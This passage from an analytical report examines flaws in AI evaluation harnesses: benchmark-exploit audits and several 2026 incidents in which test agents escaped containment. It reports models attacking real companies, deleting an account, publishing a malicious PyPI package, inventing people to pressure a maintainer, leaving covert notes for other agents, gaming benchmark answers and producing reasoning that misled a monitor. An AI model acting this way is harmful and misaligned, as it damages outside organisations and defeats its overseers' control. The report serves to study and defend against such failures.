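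The researchers also had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. Its repairs blocked almost all the original demonstrations, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ways to exploit most of the benchmarks. Only four repairs cut the exploitable share of tasks by more than half. Further rounds of repair brought the share below 10% in those four benchmarks, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others need a different design, because their weaknesses come from choices such as running the agent and the scoring program together.

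These figures measure what a determined attacker could do, not how often models exploit the flaws in ordinary tests. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. Still, fixing particular faults often left the benchmark exploitable, which is strong evidence that the main weaknesses were in the shared design.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment. BenchGuard's audit of the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks. One set of instructions named the wrong data file, and one scoring script looked for drug names when the instructions asked for the drugs' chemical notation.

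The researchers also tested BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, after experts had independently corrected 17 of them. The corrections addressed 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, that people still had to assess.

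Almost all of these defects were found in single tasks, partly because BenchGuard examines one task at a time. It combines findings that one correction would resolve, but only within a task, so a defect in shared scoring code would appear as many separate findings, if it appeared at all. Wang and colleagues' tool examined each benchmark as a whole, so its results are the better guide to how far a flaw reaches.

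Chen's October 2026 study concerns a flaw in how τ-bench's scoring function and Chen's harness fit together. τ-bench judges an agent's success partly by comparing the final state of a database with the state that a reference solution would produce. To compute that reference state, the scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution and leaves the resulting data in place. τ-bench's own program records the agent's result before this happens, so the leftover data doesn't affect its score. Chen's harness scored each conversation again after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

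Chen ran 4,320 conversations with four agents on 30 retail tasks. The agents passed the database check in 4,194 of them. When Chen replayed their recorded actions on a clean database, they passed in only 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's score fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent had the highest score.

Every task used the same scoring function, so they all had the defect, but it gave wrong scores only if a harness read the database again. An audit of only the function or only Chen's harness could easily have missed the problem. Chen also cites an earlier report that in a public archive of agent runs, 1,523 of 2,334 records from τ-bench's airline tasks had the reference solution's actions appended to the agent's own. Anyone who reuses the records could mistake those actions for the agent's, though their presence doesn't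 prove that the scores were wrong.

Chen designed eight checks to find such defects and tested them by inserting faults into scoring functions. The checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the fault visibly changed the function's behaviour. All three misses came from the same fault, in which the scoring function hides its own errors. The checks could not be applied to a benchmark that other developers had written independently, so they may need substantial changes for each framework.

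### How far this applies to containment

The audits mainly checked for wrong scores, so they give no estimate of how common containment flaws are. They also covered public code, whereas contractors' test environments are usually private. But containment flaws can spread by the same routes as scoring errors, because each user of an image gets everything in it. A password accidentally left in an image would spread in the same way as the history left in SWE-bench. Network rules are often set outside the image, so a mistake in them is more likely to spread through a default or a copied configuration file.

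Containment flaws are probably at least as likely as scoring flaws to affect a whole benchmark. AISI's version of SWE-bench uses one internet-access setting for all its tasks, so a wrong value would expose every attempt in a run. Wang and colleagues recommend setting permissions separately for each task instead of giving a whole benchmark the same generous ones. Harbor allows this, but a task's author can then make a mistake that affects only that task.

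One of BenchJack's eight classes of flaw, excessive permissions, comes close to covering containment. It includes unrestricted internet access and privileges on the host computer that a task doesn't need. This class was not among the decisive flaws in any of the ten benchmarks, but BenchJack ranked flaws by their effect on scores. An agent with unnecessary internet access may gain no points from it and still be able to reach someone else's computer.

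The two kinds of flaw can also combine. In AgentBench, another of the ten benchmarks, the researchers found a scoring program that could be made to run an agent's answer as code, inside a container that had unnecessary control over the host. Either weakness would be serious alone, but together they could let an agent take over the host. A team that treated the first as only a threat to score accuracy would have underestimated it.

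The number of affected tasks is a poor guide to how serious a containment flaw is. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, one task with a scoring flaw changes the result by at most 0.2 percentage points, but one task with a containment flaw may be enough for a breach. The remedies also differ. IQuestLab could rerun its test and Chen could replay the agents' actions, but a developer can't undo a model's entry into another organisation's system by rerunning the test.

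## One contractor's test environment and four AI developers

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in 2026. Some of its test machines had internet access when they should have been isolated, and models from all four developers used that access to break into real organisations' systems. This is the clearest public case of a containment flaw affecting several developers through shared equipment.

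### How Irregular ran the tests

Before releasing a model, developers hire Irregular to find out how useful it would be to an attacker. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, a typical job takes 48 to 72 hours. In that time the company runs at least thousands of simulations, usually on both the model due for release and a baseline model.

The breaches came from one of Irregular's most sophisticated sets of evaluations, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The instructions gave the company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses.

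Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but their check missed a little-known domain that matched this one. This made no difference in the vast majority of runs, because the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful a model targeted the real site.

Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. The rate is low, but each job includes many simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a job of 3,000 simulations would have about a 26% chance of at least one breach, and ten such jobs would have about a 95% chance. Four of the six runs that Anthropic first reported came from the same scenario, so the rate there was probably well above the average across all simulations.

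### What happened at each developer

Anthropic has published the most detail. In July it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it reported three incidents across six of those runs.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise. The model failed to retrieve the flag from its simulated target, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

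Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the PyPI registry, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's database.

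In the third incident, an internal research model was working on its assigned target when the test environment shut the target machine down because of a 24-hour limit. The model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident, which the July review had missed. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, so it could no longer reach the target or finish the task. It tried to end the test, but the command failed because Anthropic's own harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts,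 it got onto the internet and entered a third party's machine, where it collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

That makes four incidents in seven runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August, six days after Irregular notified it. One of OpenAI's models exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI doesn't name the model.

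The next day, Meta said that one of its models had gained internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular and had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta didn't name the model at first, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Meta later said the test took place in early July, before the model's release, and that the model had accessed information and changed a website's database. It also reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

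Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, reports that the fictional company in this exercise also had a real company's name. In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials left in a public repository.

The developers' figures add up to at most nine affected organisations: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Some of these may be the same organisation. Irregular found that models from several customers had attacked the same domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 came across user accounts on the real site that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there.

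### The separate causes

The companies' accounts describe four things that went wrong: the network setting, the fictional name, the agreement between Irregular and its customers, and the checks that might have caught the other three problems.

Only the network setting clearly affected all four developers. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said at a Bloomberg conference in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests. EconoTimes reports that he cited time pressure and said Irregular had corrected the problem the same day. Time pressure is a plausible cause, given turnarounds of two or three days, but it can't be the only one. The flaw was present in January and again in July, a period long enough for many such jobs.

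The name collision was a separate mistake, and it explains fewer of the breaches. It played a part at OpenAI and Google but in only one of Anthropic's four incidents, and press accounts don't make clear whether it did at Meta. A matching name is harmless in a sealed environment because the model can't reach the real site, but when the internet was open, it gave models a specific target and a reason to think that target was part of the exercise.

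Anthropic attributes the internet access to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations about tests that typically had internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential to a realistic test. These statements are consistent if Irregular's environment normally allowed some internet access and someone had to turn on isolation when a customer wanted it. In that case, the misconfiguration and the misunderstanding are the same mistake. This is an inference, and OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration in its statement.

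The misunderstanding also made the developers' instructions false. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access. Anthropic's prompts called the environment a simulation and put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. When Claude reached a real website, its instructions implied that the site had to be simulated. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

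Neither Anthropic nor Irregular made the checks that could have exposed the problem. According to Anthropic, these included testing every route to the internet before a run, watching the logs live, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day.

Irregular attributes the lapse partly to the logs. Ordinary monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions in a hacking test, so a harmful one is hard to pick out. That reasonably explains why nobody noticed the attacks, but not why the internet connection was missed. A tester can check whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet before any model uses it, without interpreting logs.

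Irregular's missing checks exposed every customer. If several developers also trusted Irregular's settings without checking them, each made a similar but separate mistake that it could have corrected itself.

### Whether there was one issue or several

Irregular maintains that all the public disclosures concern one issue. In its August account, it said that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that every later disclosure refers to "the same underlying issue" that a customer first disclosed on 30 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue.

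Good evidence suggests that the developers shared a faulty component. OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". Anthropic says all four of its incidents occurred in one environment and attributes them to a configuration error in that environment's outermost layer.

The claim about a single scenario is much harder to accept. Anthropic's first three incidents each had a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge. Neither Mythos 5's package nor the research model's scan involved a company name that happened to match a real domain.

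Irregular may have meant something narrower. It says its account focuses mainly on Anthropic's incident with the matching name, and that this incident involved several customers. If "the issue" means that incident, a single scenario could account for OpenAI's breach, Google's and perhaps Meta's, but not three of Anthropic's four. Irregular may instead have used "scenario" loosely for the whole set of evaluations. Neither reading makes the statement accurate as written, and Irregular attributes only "most" of the issues to internet access controls.

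Google's case also fits poorly with the narrow reading, because a single matching name could lead a model to one real company, but Gemini got into three. Irregular mentions a model that strayed to a second site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. This resembles part of what happened at Google, but the public accounts don't establish whether it was the same event.

Anthropic's assessment also shows that the models got online in different ways. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access. The research model went through its target machines, which were online. The early Opus 4.6 had found the same route months before.

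Whether these count as one defect depends on whether the repair belongs to the whole environment or to each scenario. A single outbound network control around the environment would have blocked all three routes, and Lahav's description of missing isolation controls and a same-day fix suggests a repair of that kind. If Irregular instead had to correct each scenario separately, there were several defects with a similar effect. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular gave few details of its repairs, so outsiders can't tell which kind was needed.

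The incidents can count as a single failure even though they happened months apart. Constantin's article places them all in May, but Anthropic's fourth was in January and Meta's was in July. The rule that groups failures between inspections treats them as one if nobody checked and corrected the setting in the meantime. The early Opus 4.6 and the research model used the same way out at least three months apart, which suggests that nobody did.

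On this evidence, the unintended internet access was a common-mode failure across the four developers. The matching name probably reached at least three of them through a shared scenario. The broken command for ending a test was specific to Anthropic.

### What the models did when their targets looked real

None of these breaches could have happened without the open connection, but most runs that had it led to no breach, so something else also had to go wrong. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had failed to solve its task or lost access to its target. Its actions there depended partly on how it interpreted signs that the systems were real.

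| Model | What it broke into | Matching name | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | No | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's website and database | Yes | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security vendor's database | No | Considered that the internet might be real, dismissed the idea and continued |
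| Anthropic's research model | A company's application | No | Stopped after recognising a real company |
| OpenAI's model | A website | Yes | Mistook the site for part of the simulation |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | A third-party service | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems | Yes | Stopped on realising that the companies were real |

Whether a model stopped or continued affected how much harm followed, but by then Gemini and the research model had both already broken into someone's systems.

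To find out why its models acted as they did, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts many times, often after editing the evidence the model saw. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays and in about 67% when researchers added a record showing that the site belonged to an established business. The figure fell to about 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that a real company had agreed to take part.

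Mythos 5's case worries Anthropic most. Researchers showed the outputs from its run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of the incoming evidence as real. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge that possibility but did not significantly change what it did. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

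A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. This supports ASD's caution about relying on prompts, especially in runs that last hundreds of turns.

The research model's decision to stop looked reassuring in July, when Anthropic noted that the newest of its three models had behaved best. Replays made it look more like luck. In replays that began when the model recognised a real company, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A small change to its instructions had a far larger effect. When researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. Gemini's decision to stop may have been equally fragile, and one incident can't show how often the model would stop again.

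Replays with other Claude models confirm that the same situation can have different outcomes. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But when Anthropic put Opus 5 in the research model's position, just before that model began attacking neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. These tests are a rough guide at best, because they covered a single turn and began in the middle of another model's work, but they suggest that no one model can be relied on to behave well in every flawed environment.

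### Supplier failure or model failure

Some observers see the episode mainly as a supplier's mistake. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a story about managing suppliers. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated.

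Irregular goes further, concluding that the incident reveals nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. The site with the matching name lacked several common protections, and most frontier models could have broken into it easily. This supports the point about capabilities, at least for that site. The point about behaviour doesn't follow, because weak security doesn't explain why a model decided to break in. It also doesn't explain the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package, which included looking for money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an account.

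In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier defence. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It now attributes the incidents to the configuration error and two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards the conclusion that let the models carry on, and a reckless willingness to keep working on a task even when others could be harmed.

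Training was partly responsible for that. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on its alignment tests. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a simulated hacking exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats these rates with caution, partly because a model would be right to conclude that such a test is simulated.

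Biased reasoning can also weaken monitoring, the next layer of defence. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

Other critics focus on the developers' responsibility as customers. CyberScoop reports that some security professionals faulted the companies for failing to design their test environments securely. Meta had blamed Irregular's configuration for its breach, but Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent a letter questioning Meta's own containment, real-time detection of unusual activity and authorisation of tests with reduced safeguards. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, complained that Meta's promised retrospective included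 only fifteen words about the website its model had breached.

The criticism of the customers seems fair. Developers choose to hand over models without their usual protections, and Anthropic also wrote the prompt that wrongly told Claude it was offline. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and it has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

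Supplier failure better explains why four developers had breaches in the same period. Nothing suggests that their models all became reckless at once, and the supplier could have closed the connection for all four. Model failure better explains why some runs ended with deleted records or a malicious package on a public registry, while others ended when the model recognised a real company.

The two are partly connected, however. Models from at least three developers mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name, so their mistakes were probably not independent, although the invented example of four developers assumes independence for simplicity.

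## Incidents of 2026 that had other causes

At least four other testing incidents became public between July and October 2026, and people often group them with Irregular's. The tracking site Felony Bench counts such incidents by developer. By 10 August it listed seven each for OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one for Meta (Paganini, 2026, *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*). These counts show whose model was involved, but not who built the test environment or what went wrong in it. It is more useful to sort the cases by the four questions about component, defect, repair and further conditions.

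### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for its answers. OpenAI (2026) says the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

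The test environment had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so test machines don't have to contact the registries. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online. Isolation from the host also failed, but OpenAI's outbound network controls held until an agent exploited that flaw.

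OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took that installation offline, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began using a separate, previously unknown flaw.

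The June compromise and the July breach therefore involved the same component but different defects, and repairing one did not prevent the other. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) is more optimistic, calling the speed of repair the leading factor in security and praising OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast repair is valuable, but it protects only against flaws that someone has already found. Agents started using the next flaw about a day after OpenAI's tests resumed.

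Within OpenAI, this was a common-mode failure because many test runs depended on the same service. Artifactory was meant to supply software, not to carry messages between agents, so its misuse weakened both the separation between runs and the barrier to the internet. METR's independent assessment (2026) describes agents that came across this unsanctioned "message board" and then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

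It is harder to establish whether the failure extended to other developers. If another developer relied on a vulnerable copy of Artifactory to keep its tests offline, its harness had failed too, even if no model ever escaped. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on a different Artifactory flaw, from 2024, that describes the software as widely used, including in AI pipelines. But neither AVID nor JFrog names another AI developer that used Artifactory to keep tests offline. Most companies probably use it only to store and distribute software, so the flaw could have affected fewer harnesses than Artifactory's popularity suggests.

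ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog's new version fixed several flaws that could combine into a critical attack when a setting called Anonymous Access is on. This requirement further limits exposure to the most serious attack, because the setting is off by default and JFrog advises against it for production systems. That is only partly reassuring for AI developers. An operator might well turn the setting on in a test environment, because test machines need packages and are safer if they hold no passwords.

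JFrog repaired its cloud service for all customers at once, but customers who run their own copy, as OpenAI did, have to install the new version themselves. On the public evidence, this was a failure at one developer that could have become a common-mode failure across several. The agents also needed far more than an open connection. JFrog says the full chain of events took three million GPU hours (hours of work by the processors that run AI models). OpenAI notes that its research model was trained while agents could already exchange notes and get online through Artifactory, so it may have learned to look for such routes.

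### The UK AI Security Institute

On 25 July, AISI began a routine test that compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 events. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the other two, which occurred in the same run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

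By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had no recorded events in 44 runs between them. The rate for Mythos 5, about 21%, is far above Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

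AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But as OpenAI explains, the instructions did not cover how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. Authorisation failed, meaning the rules about what an agent may do with access it is supposed to have.

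The harness did not keep the agents from acting on outsiders. As AISI stresses, no model escaped its sandbox, but the sandbox is only one part of a harness. The harness also had no monitor designed to watch the test live. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

By the four questions, this was a common-mode failure, because two developers' models worked in the same test with the same gap in its rules, and one technical limit on internet use could have stopped both. A list of permitted sites might not have been enough, because agents misused GitHub, a code-sharing site where security tools are often available. The limit would also have had to stop agents from posting or changing anything.

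One of OpenAI's two events was also partly a cascade, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent, Mythos 5, had left in public.

Task design and the models' conduct also contributed to the incidents. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. In other runs, an agent had all the instructions it needed and still acted outside them.

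### Kimi K3

In August, the US company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, had escaped an AISI sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Frontier had run the test on its own using Inspect, AISI's free framework. Insurance Journal (2026) reported the claim along with AISI's reply that its software had no "inherent vulnerability" and that Frontier's configuration had caused the problem.

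Frontier later clarified that the sandbox had blocked most of the internet. A list of addresses permitted for installing and updating software also included GitHub. Kimi K3 found the benchmark's public files there and read the answers instead of solving the tasks, but it did not attack anyone. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier had not meant to allow any internet access.

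The list left a way out of the test environment, which was a containment flaw even though its only known effect was a false score. An agent with a different task might have used the same opening to do harm. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* instead classifies the incident as a failure of benchmark integrity and outbound control, not of containment.

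Which component was at fault depends on who is right in the dispute between Frontier and AISI. The way Inspect works somewhat supports AISI's side. Inspect is offline by default, and an incomplete custom configuration leaves the connection open. A list that permits GitHub and blocks most other sites matches neither case, so somebody probably wrote it for this purpose.

This was one tester's mistake if Frontier wrote the list, but a common-mode failure if the list came with the benchmark, because everyone who ran that benchmark unchanged would have had the same flaw. Paganini warns that other models are probably finding the same shortcut, so published scores may partly measure network settings. That would be true only where other testers used the same list, and AISI says Frontier has offered no detailed evidence for its claims. For now, the incident is better classed as a single failure.

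Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also blamed the model, arguing that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails that other models have. One run in one environment can't establish that. Frontier would need to show that other models left GitHub alone in the same sandbox. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did considerably worse things in other tests that summer.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during a third-party alignment evaluation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three such events involving the company Trajectory Labs and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

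These facts don't identify the control that failed or link it to another tester's equipment, so they can't establish a common-mode failure. If one wrong setting caused all three events and nobody corrected it in between, they would count as a single failure. The case is still a useful warning that tests need strong containment even when they aren't mainly meant to measure hacking ability.

### The case for a shared practice

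No known component links these cases to one another or to Irregular's environment. ComplexDiscovery therefore argues against treating the summer's disclosures as one escape repeated at several companies. It cites the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which found three kinds of failure in the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and warned that organisations that confuse them could make the wrong corrections. OpenAI also describes the AISI and Irregular incidents as separate from the one at Hugging Face.

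The argument for a connection is that the testers all trusted a stated boundary that nobody had tested. Ticong makes a similar argument about Kimi K3, writing that testers should check containment from the model's position instead of assuming it from the configuration. This argument fits the Kimi K3 and Irregular cases well. Both testers believed their machines were cut off from the internet, and a few attempted connections from inside the sandbox could have shown otherwise.

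OpenAI's case fits less well. Its boundary was a real technical barrier, and an ordinary connection test would not have revealed the flaw. Only someone who attacked Artifactory itself, with skill comparable to the models', might have found it first. However, OpenAI had evidence from May and June that agents could get through the service, so when it resumed testing on 7 July, it relied heavily on a boundary that had already failed.

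AISI's case hardly fits, because nobody believed that the agents were offline. AISI relied on the models to stay within limits that it had not fully stated. It says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI similarly says it balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Both cases fit a looser description, in which testers kept arrangements that had seemed safe with weaker models.

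Ciaran Martin, the former UK cyber security chief, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This is close to right, but OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert about an ExploitGym run two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. The weakness there was in how staff handled the alert.

The models may also share a tendency to exploit flaws in their test environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said in the same article that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. In October, the research organisation Transluce reported in *Incident Investigations* that other developers' models (MiniMax, the GLM series and Grok) had tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs, though it did not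 establish that any had succeeded. If most capable models try to exploit the flaws they find, unrelated flaws at different testers will lead to similar-looking incidents.

A shared practice usually doesn't make failures common-mode, because each tester's mistake is in a separate component. The distinction between separate and common-mode failures is less clear when the practice has a common source. Reliability engineers accept shared procedures as a coupling factor, and AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier AI testing. If testers copied those choices from one another or from the same guidance, their failures were not fully independent. But none of the accounts identifies a source for the choices, so the incidents are still best described as separate failures with partly similar causes.

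### Why the answer changes the remedy

When a shared component is faulty, its supplier can fix it once for everyone, and a developer can reduce its exposure by using a different one. Neither helps much when the problem is a shared practice. A developer that left Irregular for a contractor with the same habits would avoid one wrong setting but remain exposed to similar mistakes. The table compares how three measures might have worked in the cases whose causes are reasonably clear.

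| Incident | Checking the boundary before the test | Using a different supplier or product | Monitoring the test live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Would have found the open connection | Would have avoided this setting | Any internet traffic would have been a warning |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Would have needed an expert attack on Artifactory | Would have avoided this flaw, but perhaps not others | Would have helped only if staff acted on alerts |
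| AISI | Little use, because the connection was intentional | Little use if the new environment had the same permissions | Would have had to distinguish attacks from ordinary downloads |
| Kimi K3 | Would have found that GitHub was reachable | Little use if Frontier wrote the list | Would have shown the model downloading the answers |

No measure works well in every row. The AISI case requires a decision about what agents may do online and a technical limit that enforces it, and neither a connection test nor a new supplier provides these.

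In the invented example of four developers, separate environments made a breach at all four about a thousand times less likely but did not change the expected number of developers with a breach. Suppose the developers instead keep the shared environment and adopt a check that finds four out of five containment flaws before testing starts. The expected number falls to a fifth, but a breach at all four becomes only five times less likely.

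Better practice therefore does more than separate components to reduce the number of breaches, and a developer could spend heavily on a second harness and still have as many as before. Separate components are more useful for preventing breaches from happening at many developers at once.

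## What software supply-chain incidents show about shared components

Evaluation harnesses have a short public record of failure, nearly all of it from 2026, while ordinary software has a longer one. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, which contain further components. A program's software supply chain is all the code, build tools and distributors it depends on, and a flaw at one point can reach everyone further along the chain.

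### Log4Shell and components nobody had listed

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. In July 2013, its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature contributed by a user. The feature contained a flaw, now known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker run code on a computer by getting certain text into its logs. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, more than eight years later. By then, developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages.

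According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the maintainers released a fix on 10 December, 16 days after the flaw was reported. Outsiders had started discussing it publicly the day before, so attackers and defenders began at about the same time. By the end of the month, researchers had found four more flaws in Log4j, so many organisations that had just upgraded had to do so again.

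Many organisations found it harder to locate Log4j than to patch it. Its maintainers had no list of users, and many users had never chosen it, because it came inside another product. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

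The flaw was widespread, but the Board concluded that attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted, although nobody collects reliable figures. As with containment flaws, counting the places that have a defect doesn't give the number of breaches.

An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator can depend on the evaluator's framework in the same unknowing way.

### XZ Utils and images that kept the flaw

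XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) to a version released in February 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. Most major Linux distributions had included the backdoored version only in their test editions, and they withdrew it within days.

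The backdoor stayed in some container images for much longer. In August 2025, the security firm Binarly reported that 35 images on Docker Hub, a public registry, still contained it. Some were Debian's own images from the period, and others were built on top of those. Debian's maintainers chose to leave theirs in place as historical artefacts. They considered the risk low, partly because the backdoor works only if the container runs a remote-login service, which few containers do.

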